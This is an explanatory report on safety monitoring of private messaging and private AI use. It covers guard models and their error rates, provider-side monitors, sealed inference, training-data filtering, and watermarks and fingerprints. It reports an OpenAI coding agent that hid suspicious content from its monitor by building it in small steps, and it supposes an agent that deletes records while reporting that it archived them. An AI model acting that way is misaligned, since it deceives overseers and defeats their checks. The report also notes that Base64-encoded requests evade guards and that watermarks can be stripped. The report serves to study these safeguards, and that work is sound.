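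EU law generally protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exception to search them for child abuse. In July 2026 the EU renewed a temporary one (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, valid until 3 April 2028. The regulation allows companies to scan but does not require them to, and it expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use the exception (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

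Negotiations over a permanent law, which opponents call "Chat Control", have gone on since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal would have covered encrypted messages. By June 2026 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had provisionally agreed to exclude them. France's representative described this as a concession by the governments to the Parliament.

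The remaining dispute is largely about whether searches should require suspicion. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search all their users' unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches to be aimed at particular people, approved in advance and limited to known material. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported in late November that the talks had stalled over this and that bypassing the Parliament's negotiators was under discussion.

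The Parliament's approach would answer the objection to searching people without suspicion. It would also avoid most of the false alarms in the illustrative example, because matching against a list produces fewer errors than using a classifier. If it were extended to encrypted messages, the scanning software might have to be installed on every phone before any order was issued. Abelson and colleagues object to that too, because an attacker could misuse the software even on phones where no judge had approved a search.

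The exclusion of encrypted messages became less certain at the start of December, when Reuter reported on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year. According to the German Bar Association, the proposal would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow companies to check content on users' devices. This is the association's reading of a draft that has not been agreed. Under the proposal, each company would decide for itself whether to scan.

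Both sides tried to influence the governments before their ambassadors met on 2 December. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU reached agreement "without delay", according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026).

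The next negotiating session was set for 8 December 2026, and Reuter thought it far from certain that the talks would finish then. If they fail, the interim rules, including their exclusion of encrypted messages, will continue to apply until April 2028.

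## Checks that run alongside a private AI system

An on-device message check works only while the messaging company controls the app. With a private AI system, someone else often has that control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can install checks there itself. In sealed inference, the company that owns the hardware chooses which checks run on that hardware. The developer of an open-weight model has no control after release but can decide beforehand what the model learns.

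### Guard models on the operator's own machines

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens what goes into and comes out of an AI model. Anyone can download one of the many open guard models, so an operator can run it without sending data to an outside company. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A user or another program sends a request to the operator's server.
2. An input guard scores the request, and the server either refuses it or passes it to the model.
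3. The model starts to answer. If it is working as an agent, it may also open files or run commands, and the server records each action and its result.
4. An output guard reads the answer as the model writes it. If the score crosses a threshold, the server stops the answer.
5. The server saves the exchange and the scores in a log, and alerts the operator's staff to serious cases.

The operator needs an output guard as well as an input guard because a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. In an example from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a user asks how toxic a pesticide is, and several paragraphs in, the answer turns into instructions for making a poison. An agent may also read a web page containing instructions hidden from the user.

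HaloGuard 2.0 is an open output guard from Astroware AI. After each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the probability that the answer so far is harmful. It raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that drift into harm. Checking 64 answers at once on one data-centre processor took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer, so the delay is unlikely to deter operators.

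A guard can do well on standard tests by relying mostly on the question rather than the answer. The guard that Lenin and colleagues first trained learned to do this because 98% of the harmful answers in its training set were harmful from the first token. When the researchers tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 answers, including many that turned harmful partway through, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms. An operator can run the same kind of paired test before relying on a guard.

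### How often guard models are wrong

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese and on 5,000 responses to them. The guards also judged the reasoning that models wrote before answering, which can contain dangerous instructions even when the model then refuses. The table shows results for two guards that balanced the two kinds of error well.

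| Guard model | What it judged | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Requests | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final answers | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Written reasoning | 13.7% | 15.8% |

Three other AI models labelled items as harmful or not by majority vote, with people settling some cases, so these rates partly measure disagreement between AI systems. Most of the other guards did worse. Even the good ones failed when an attacker wrote the request in a simple code such as Base64. PolyGuard-8B's score on final answers, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 84 to 30 out of 100. The guards that gave explanations rarely identified the right passage, so a human reviewer would still have to read the whole exchange.

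More than half of the requests in this test were harmful. In an office, nearly all requests are harmless, so most flags would probably be false alarms, as with a classifier that searches private messages. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, on ordinary traffic, versions of its guard blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text requests on average. At that rate, a company whose staff sent 10,000 harmless text requests a day would block roughly 370 to 505 of them. The rate was 0.6% or less for harmless requests that combined text with other media such as images, so an operator should measure false alarms on its own traffic.

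*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four older guards with general-purpose language models doing the same job. The general-purpose models flagged 33% of harmless items on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its rules cover only four kinds of harm.

The best choice depends on how common harm is and how much a miss costs. Hu calculates the average cost per item as

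R = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × M

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, F is the share of harmless items flagged, M is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Among the general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice, because it averages 0.12 errors per item and Qwen averages 0.18. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, Qwen is better, with a weighted average of 0.22 against OLMo's 0.36. A company worried about rude replies should therefore choose a different guard from one worried about weapons instructions.

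### Watching what an agent does

A guard that checks only text helps little when the harm is an action. HaloGuard 2.0, for instance, checks an agent's commands only if they appear in the text of its answer. If the company's agent deletes customer records but reports that it archived them, the report looks harmless.

Guard models are more accurate when they are trained on records of what agents do. In *BraveGuard* (2026), off-the-shelf guard models correctly judged 38.8% of runs in which an AI agent operated a computer, while guards trained on such runs correctly judged 82.4%. But false alarms are still a problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors came from safe runs. A small company that gets a few alarms a week can check each one against its database's own log, but a firm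 with thousands of agents would struggle to check them all.

Some protections don't need a classifier. The operator can deny the agent permission to delete records, or have the software hold every bulk deletion until an employee approves it.

An operator can act on what its monitoring finds, as OpenAI did with its own coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor reads the whole exchange, including the agent's reasoning and commands. One agent tried to hide suspicious content by building it in small steps, none of which looked dangerous alone. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this and reworded them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

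Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in local or custom setups, but the monitoring may still have missed a larger share of the incidents.

These checks suit an operator that wants to catch misbehaviour, but a fraudster with a downloaded model can leave them out. A company's checks can still catch misuse by employees, because employees don't control the system.

### Provider checks on a customer's private work

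Some providers of closed models have tried to keep checks in place where customers want secrecy. Claude Gov has a monitor, but Anthropic cannot see its scores. OpenAI negotiated more control over its classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates the safety classifiers. OpenAI does not install models on devices in the field, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI wrote that it could therefore check for itself that nobody used its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions.

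This gives OpenAI a technical means of enforcement that Anthropic lacks, but only if the customer accepts a system that OpenAI runs. A forbidden use may also be hard for a classifier to recognise. The contract allows all lawful purposes, and a request to search phone records may not reveal whose records they are or whether a court has approved the search. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates.

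For businesses, both companies have designed monitoring that keeps conversations away from their own staff. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for customers whose prompts it does not store. Automated systems compare related exchanges, because someone preparing a cyberattack may ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary research. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

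When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI's staff still review because U.S. law requires the company to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

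Anthropic developed its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in response to businesses that objected to its 30-day retention rule. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The records can stay in the customer's cloud account. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

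Sending the flag to the customer works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to know, but badly if the customer is planning the attack. OpenAI's version allows for that second case, since a category and a severity rating may be enough to justify closing an account. But they don't show whether the flag was right, so an innocent security researcher might have to reveal private work to win an appeal. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

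### Incognito Chat, step by step

A person using a chatbot at home has no security team to receive such alerts. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI assistant in WhatsApp or the Meta AI app without Meta being able to read the conversation. Confer, an assistant from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, had already combined protected hardware with remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the hardware is running.

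Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, the system Meta built for summarising WhatsApp messages. Meta described that system in 2025, and Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it handles a chat:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine app without showing whose it is.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly sees the user's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta receives the encrypted request without the address.
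3. The protected hardware sends the phone a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The phone checks the fingerprint against a public log and sends nothing if they do not match.
4. The phone and the sealed machine agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the question.
5. The sealed machine decrypts the question, and the model writes an answer.
6. The machine encrypts the answer and sends it back to the phone.
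7. The machine erases the exchange from its memory, having never written it to a disk.

A private AI system is more complicated than encrypted messaging because the model has to read a message to answer it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that a chatbot's provider is often one end of the conversation, so encrypting the connection does not keep the conversation from the provider. Sealed hardware moves the provider's end into a part of the data centre that Meta's employees cannot see into.

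### Checks inside the sealed system

Inside the sealed machine, a model can refuse a dangerous request or suggest a helpline to someone who mentions suicide. A separate classifier can run there too and block an answer the model should not have given. Neither needs to send Meta any information. A classifier would be especially useful when a chatbot gives a distressed person bad advice, because the model itself is at fault.

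It is unclear which classifiers Incognito Chat uses. Christakis and Swire name several, including the guard model Llama Guard 2, but the Meta page they cite describes an assistant built on Llama 3, which is older than Incognito Chat's model, Muse Spark. The essay *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* interprets Meta's public statements as promising only refusals by the model itself.

Meta lets a limited set of technical logs, such as error messages, leave the sealed machines. Its design also aims to stop outsiders from working out a classifier's verdict from the amount of data it sends to other parts of the system. A provider could choose to let more out:

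| What leaves the sealed system | What the provider could do | What the user risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the content | Test the model itself and wait for user reports | Harmful answers that nobody notices |
| Daily totals of refusals | Spot a sudden change after an update | Very little, if each total covers many people |
| A category and severity, tied to an account | Warn or suspend the user | A record linking them to self-harm or drugs, for example |
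| The flagged conversation | Have a person judge it and call for help | Exposure to reviewers, courts and thieves |

Aggregate counts could reveal a fault without exposing anyone. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* suggests releasing coarse, slightly randomised counts to support advertising, and the same method could count refusals. If the model usually refused 10,000 requests a day about methods of self-harm, and the number fell to 2,000 after an update, Meta would know that something had probably broken, even if it added random noise of a few hundred to each total. However, the counts would not enable Meta to help any particular person.

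Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a plan to make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI while automated systems look for safety problems. A small team of human reviewers might still see chats that involve threats to someone's life or other critical risks. Privacy Guides could not tell whether OpenAI meant to hide messages from its servers completely or only to encrypt the chat history after the servers had processed it.

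OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, that encryption, protected hardware and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. The talk's abstract lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because every new version has a new fingerprint, which is of little use until somebody has inspected the software.

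### When nobody can review a case

Christakis and Swire expect checks inside the sealed system to miss ambiguous requests, new ways of tricking the model, and harmful requests that build up over many messages. Classifiers for ordinary chatbots miss these too, but a human reviewer may later notice the mistake, and the developer can use the case to improve the classifier. In a sealed chat, the evidence disappears unless the user reports it. Erasing each exchange also prevents the provider from comparing conversations, a step that OpenAI and Anthropic consider necessary for detecting serious misuse.

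The provider also cannot warn the police about a threat it cannot read. Christakis and Swire expect law-enforcement agencies to cite cases such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which led to wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI. But OpenAI could read its users' conversations and still did not refer that case to the police, so access does not guarantee that a provider will act on a threat. Police would still have other evidence, such as location records and data on a suspect's phone.

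Sealing chats may also protect the provider in court. Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits argue that a chatbot company knew, or should have known, that its system could cause harm. Careful monitoring creates records that plaintiffs can use against a company, and a company that seals its chats has few such records to hand over. Christakis and Swire think courts and regulators may have to judge how the company designed the model and its classifiers, since they cannot examine how it handled individual conversations. A plaintiff could still argue that the company should have foreseen the harm.

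Messaging companies have a better excuse than AI providers for not knowing what their services carry. People write the messages they send each other on WhatsApp, whereas Meta's model writes the replies in every Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire describe this as an accountability gap with no real equivalent in messaging, because the company produces content that it cannot inspect.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

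A developer can also try to release a model that never learned dangerous material, which requires no observation after release. Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove safeguards that the developer added after the main training, but it is harder to teach the model dangerous material it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as models with existing post-training safeguards could resist.

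That is strong resistance compared with other safeguards, but the attack is still inexpensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would need about 12 billion billion operations. One modern data-centre processor can do that in less than a day. Collecting the text would probably be harder than paying for the computation.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or a search tool supplied. Filtering therefore does less to stop an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. The results may not hold for the largest open models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

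Filtering training data suits specialised knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. OpenAI, for example, filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it trained its gpt-oss models. Filtering would not prevent romance scams, which need only fluent, affectionate writing that no developer would remove. Hacking knowledge is hard to separate from programming knowledge. Filtering also would not stop a company's agent from deleting records, since an agent has to know how to delete things.

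Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't reduce the user's privacy, because nobody has to monitor how the model is used. The main drawback is that the model is less helpful to people with a good reason to ask about that subject, such as a vaccine researcher who runs a model locally to protect unpublished work.

### Privacy objections and replies

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages partly because no other person seems to be listening. A check that can report users means someone else could learn what they said. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that even rare reports would undermine the promise of a private chat, since users could not predict what would trigger one. A classifier's result can change with the wording of a question, so the provider could not publish a clear rule for what gets reported. As a result, someone with a worrying symptom might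 decide not to ask the chatbot about it.

Reported conversations can also reach people the provider didn't intend to see them. Once a flagged chat is in a review queue, a court can demand it or a thief can steal it. According to OpenAI, The New York Times demanded 20 million stored ChatGPT conversations in its lawsuit against the company. OpenAI opposed the demand.

A defender of reporting can answer that a person whose life a user threatens also has interests and never agreed to the secrecy. Sealed hardware could also make reporting narrower than in an ordinary chatbot, because attestation could show that the system was running one particular classifier and that only a category could leave the hardware. Users still could not predict the classifier's decisions, and a category such as "self-harm" is itself sensitive. The defence is most persuasive for imminent threats to life and much less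 so for the broad range of topics that ordinary safety classifiers flag.

Attestation also requires users to trust that AMD and Nvidia built their chips properly, that Fastly will not help Meta identify people, and that somebody competent has examined the code. Meta had only partly kept its promises to let outside researchers inspect that code when *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* appeared.

Two security firms examined the underlying system before Incognito Chat launched. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, including a way for malicious software on the host to read protected memory. Meta fixed those eight before putting the system into service. NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the message-summarising service kept no messages. Some hardware weaknesses remained. Meta acknowledges, for instance, that its graphics processors do not encrypt their memory.

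Supporters reply that exploiting such weaknesses takes far more skill than looking something up in a company database. The relay also makes it hard to route a particular person's chat to a compromised machine, and someone who broke in later would find no old conversations. These protections are a large improvement on an ordinary chatbot for most users, but they are less reassuring for a dissident whose government has the resources to attack the hardware.

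When someone reads an employee's conversations with a workplace AI, it is often the employer. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep these conversations from Anthropic's staff, but it gives flagged ones to the employer's staff, which may include a question about an illness or a complaint about a manager. Companies reply that employees already expect some monitoring, and that a bank or law firm must control who sees its clients' information.

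An operator can reduce the intrusion by recording an agent's commands in full but keeping people's conversations only when a guard flags them. It can also have someone outside the employee's chain of command review the flags. Deleting logs sooner would also help, but logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted before OpenAI discovered some of its June incidents.

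## Evidence gathered from outside the private setting

Investigators can gather evidence from outside a private conversation even when nobody can check the conversation itself. A messaging company can see an account's activity, some users will give researchers their conversations, and a text or image may carry traces of the model that made it.

### How WhatsApp spots a spammer without reading messages

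An account that sends 100 messages in 15 seconds looks suspicious whatever the messages say. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes automatic checks at three points:

1. When someone registers, the system examines the phone number, the mobile carrier and the internet address. It is more suspicious of a number similar to one that spammers recently used, or of a network they have used before.
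2. While the account is active, the system watches how fast it sends messages, how many groups it creates and how many recipients don't have the sender in their contacts. It also notes whether the "typing" notice ever appears, because a simple spam program may not trigger it.
3. When people block or report the account, the system considers who is complaining. A report about a stranger's first message counts for more than a burst of reports that people may have coordinated.

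A new account that messages dozens of people may belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new phone number. In such cases, WhatsApp's system also factors in how suspicious the registration looked. It learns from accounts WhatsApp has already banned, so it can catch similar ones after fewer messages.

These checks run on WhatsApp's servers, so a spammer can't remove them by installing an altered app, as they could with a forwarding limit. After each ban, the spammer also needs another phone number. But the method works only when abuse involves unusual activity, and a single threat from an established account looks like any other message.

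Some information about a chat, including profile pictures, is not encrypted. Kamara and colleagues reported in 2021 that WhatsApp was using such information to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child sexual abuse material.

### What the monthly bans measure

In early 2019 WhatsApp had 1.5 billion users and was banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. Roughly 20% of the bans happened at registration, and over 75% were of accounts that no user had recently reported. The monthly total is now "tens of millions", according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*.

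WhatsApp publishes separate monthly reports for India under the 2021 rules that also demand tracing a message's first sender. It banned 5,470,958 Indian accounts in April 2026, nearly 1.35 million of them before any user complained, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies*. The share banned before any complaint was about 25%, compared with about 20% in June 2025. NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June* put that month's total bans at more than 9.8 million.

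The 25% does not necessarily mean that automatic detection has worsened since 2019. An account that somebody reported long ago has no *recent* report, so it could count towards the 2019 figure but not the Indian one. Indian bans may have fallen because there were fewer spammers or because WhatsApp caught a smaller share of them. The number of bans is not enough to tell which, because nobody knows how many abusive accounts the company missed.

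The published figures are also a poor guide to how many bans are mistaken. WhatsApp received 9,421 appeals against bans through its Indian complaints process in April 2026, equal to about 0.2% of that month's bans, but spammers with hundreds of numbers may not bother to appeal and innocent people may not know how.

On 3 August 2026, WhatsApp blocked some accounts for up to a day while it checked their "account activity and device info", The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026) reported. One user said their work depended on the app. The company acknowledged that it sometimes makes mistakes but did not explain what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026).

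### Counting AI servers left open to the internet

Someone who downloads a model needs no account with its maker, so the maker can't monitor use the way a messaging provider monitors sending patterns. The nearest equivalent is data about the networks and servers where people run models. Ollama, a program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone scanning internet addresses can then find it and see which models it holds.

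SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to study hosts running Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. That count is broadly consistent with the 152,137 addresses that *Ollama in the Wild* found over a year.

Most of these hosts were not available all the time. The researchers saw 36% only once, while the 13% they saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of observations. They describe a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts. That figure is a better guide than the total to how many open servers are running at a given time, because the total includes machines that appeared briefly and may count some machines twice if their addresses changed.

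About 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling, which lets a model use other software or run code. At least 201 hosts, or about 0.1%, used standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. More hosts may run models without safeguards, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions, and a model whose owner has removed its safety training doesn't need such instructions.

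A scan misses every server whose owner kept Ollama's default setting or put the server behind a firewall. It should therefore miss a bank's internal assistant and a careful fraudster's laptop. As a result, the scan underestimates private use and probably makes operators look more careless than they are. It also can't show how anyone used a server, only what the server could do.

WhatsApp can ban an account, but a researcher who finds an open server can only tell the owner or the network company. Even that may be difficult, because the researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Cloud companies can shut down a customer's machine, but nobody has the same control over a home computer.

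An open server can also mislead investigators. A stranger can use it to write scam messages at the owner's expense, or send harmful traffic through it so that the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. An investigator who traces the traffic to the household may wrongly accuse the owner.

Sealed inference can remove even this information, as Incognito Chat does with its anonymous credentials and outside relay. A provider could still limit how many credentials each account receives per day. That would slow bulk misuse without revealing who asked what, but the provider still could not detect a suspicious pattern spread over several chats.

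### What samples leave out

A sample of actual conversations can show what people say, which account and server data cannot. But some people and conversations are more likely to end up in the sample than others.

| Sample | What it tends to miss | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Public WhatsApp groups | Family chats and one-to-one messages | Overestimates the share of political and viral messages |
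| Chats donated by users | Groups that donors would rather hide | Underestimates illegal or embarrassing content |
| Donated chatbot logs | Conversations that could incriminate the donor | Underestimates deliberate misuse |
| Chatbot transcripts posted online | Dull or confidential conversations | Overestimates how often models behave strangely |
| Modified models on public sites | Models that people exchange privately | Underestimates the number of models made for abuse |
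| Abuse seen on hosted models | People who avoid a provider's monitoring | Underestimates misuse by careful criminals |

The studies of Checkpoint and forwarding limits used public groups. According to WhatsApp, about 90% of messages in 2019 went from one person to another, and most groups had fewer than ten people. Researchers can study political rumours well in large public groups, but they can learn little there about harassment between former partners.

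Data donation reaches more private conversations. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built WhatsApp Explorer, a tool that lets users share chats with researchers. Garimella's study of villagers in northern India found that harmful messages were a small share of the total, but it used donated group chats, so it may underestimate that share.

Chatbot logs are in one way easier to donate than messages between people, because most involve only one person, who can consent to sharing them. That person cannot consent for others the chat describes, such as a sister who is ill. People whose agent has deleted their files may be glad to share the log, but a fraudster will not share theirs. Donated logs should therefore be better evidence of misbehaviour by the AI than of misuse by its users.

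People are more likely to post a transcript of an AI conversation on social media when the AI did something odd. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted scheming incidents from such posts. Its count is useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour but not for estimating how common they are.

Researchers could reduce both errors by inviting a random sample of users to donate everything they write over the next month. Donors could not choose afterwards what to share, though they might avoid sensitive questions because they knew someone would read them. The researchers should also report how many people refused, because those people may differ from the donors in the behaviour under study.

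### Public copies and comparable hosted models

Developers and regulators can monitor the modified models that people publish. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals available on hosting sites: download counts, the original model the uploader names, and the example images. Uploaders can falsify much of this information, and it disappears when models move to private forums or file-sharing sites.

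Testing a suspicious image model by generating images can itself produce illegal material. Mai and colleagues describe a way to test the small add-ons that specialise an image generator without generating any pictures. A tester feeds random noise through the model and add-on, records their internal activity, and uses a classifier to check whether the pattern resembles that of add-ons made to produce child abuse images. A site could screen uploads this way before deciding whether to remove a model, but the method only detects a type of content and cannot identify whose face an add-on depicts.

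Where researchers look also affects which victims they find. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai carried celebrity tags. A study of the forum 4chan, cited by Mai and colleagues, found that 55.8% of the people targeted for AI-made nude images were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Mai and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards people the user knows, but some of the difference may come from studying a different site.

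Providers can also try to infer what happens on private machines from abuse of similar models they host. Tse and colleagues recommend this, along with sharing early warnings between companies, but they accept that it can reveal types of misuse without closing the gap in visibility. If scammers start asking hosted models to imitate a new kind of bank message, they are probably asking downloaded models too. The provider cannot infer how often this happens on private machines, because people who expect a refusal or a ban have a reason to use a private copy.

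The inference also depends on hosts looking for abuse. In another study cited by Mai and colleagues, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70% complied. A service that does not refuse such requests seems unlikely to keep useful records of them.

This method is stronger for misbehaviour when the hosted and private models have the same weights. If Z.AI sees GLM-5.3 delete files without permission on its own servers, a company running an unmodified copy could face the same fault. Retraining the model or changing its instructions or tools could make the fault more or less likely, so the company would still need to test its own agent.

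### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that can show which model produced a text or image. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit can often tell that a clip is synthetic but rarely which model made it. A watermark still detectable in the clip would identify the model.

In text, the pattern can lie in the choice of words. A model writes one token at a time, usually with several reasonable options for the next one. A common design works like this:

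1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red".
2. It slightly raises the probability of every green token.
3. The model chooses a token, and the software makes a new division for the next one.
4. Later, someone with the key recreates the divisions and counts the green tokens in a text.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the detector calculates

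z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

This measures how far the count is above half, in standard deviations. A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 scores about 4.2. An unmarked text has less than a one in 50,000 chance of scoring that high.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm at a score of 4, which wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 30,000. The table shows the share of marked texts it would find if the colours of different tokens were independent. The figures are calculated for the simple design above, not measured on a commercial watermark.

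| Length of text | Found if 65% of tokens are green | Found if 55% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 17% | 0.2% |
| 200 tokens | 59% | 0.4% |
| 400 tokens | 98% | 2.5% |

An essay may be long enough to identify easily, but a short scam message is not. A platform that checked ten million unmarked posts a day would also wrongly flag about 330 of them.

The loss of quality depends on how strongly the software favours green tokens. To raise their share from 50% to 65%, it has to multiply the odds of choosing green by about 1.9. If a red token is 99% likely to come next, the model will still choose it about 98% of the time, so an obvious word usually stays in place. Predictable text, such as computer code, therefore carries a weaker mark. Favouring green tokens more strongly would make short texts easier to identify, but the model would also choose more unsuitable words.

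Editing a text weakens its watermark by replacing some of the model's words. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can remove, forge or degrade such signals with fairly simple methods. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text, and a matching one does not prove where the text came from.

### Marks and fingerprints in open weights

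The software that favours green tokens normally runs beside the model, so anyone with the weights can leave it out. A developer can build the pattern into an open-weight model by generating a large amount of watermarked text and training the model on it. The model then learns to produce the pattern without the extra software.

Later changes to the model can undo that training. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks became undetectable after common modifications such as compression, further training, merging with another model or removing parts of the network. In the simple example, if retraining lowered the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%, a detector would need about 1,600 tokens instead of 180 for an even chance of recognising the text.

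This is a serious problem because people often run modified copies. In the SentinelLABS scan, 72% of the compression formats observed used only four bits per parameter. The detection rate for the original model may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for the copies in use. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have no standard test for realistic combinations of changes, such as compressing a model and then retraining it.

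According to Mai and colleagues, the evidence on whether retraining removes image watermarks is mixed. If police find an abuse image on a seized computer, a surviving watermark may show which model made it, and other evidence on the computer may help them decide whether the owner created the image or downloaded it.

Other marks identify the model itself. A developer can train the model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. An investigator can then send the phrase to an unknown chatbot and see whether the answer matches. This could help a user who wants to report a chatbot but doesn't know which model it runs. The developer can also hide a pattern of tiny changes in the model's parameters, but the investigator then needs the model file to check for it.

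A fingerprint can link a modified model to its parent even if the developer added no mark. Two models trained separately usually begin with different random parameters, so their final parameters would not be expected to match closely. A retrained copy begins with its parent's parameters and often keeps much of their pattern. An investigator can measure the similarity between two models' parameters and calculate how unlikely it would be if the models had been trained independently.

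Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two particular models are related takes little effort, but mapping a site such as Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Comparing each new upload only with the most popular original models would be easier, though it would miss some parent models. Current methods also work less well when someone has merged several models or trained a new model on another model's answers.

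Fingerprints are especially useful to an operator who wants to prevent misbehaviour. Suppose a company downloads an unlabelled model, and researchers then discover that a popular base model tends to delete files. The company could use a fingerprint to check whether the finding applies to its copy. Someone selling a model for fraud, by contrast, would have a reason to disguise it.

Few developers seem to be preparing for either use. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods for safety. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

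### Privacy objections and safeguards

Metadata shows who someone messages and when, which can be as revealing as the messages themselves. It can show, for example, that someone messages a cancer clinic every week, or messaged a journalist just before a leak. Kamara and colleagues recommend analyzing metadata on the user's device where possible, and conclude that this preserves privacy if the analysis does not store, use or send decrypted messages.

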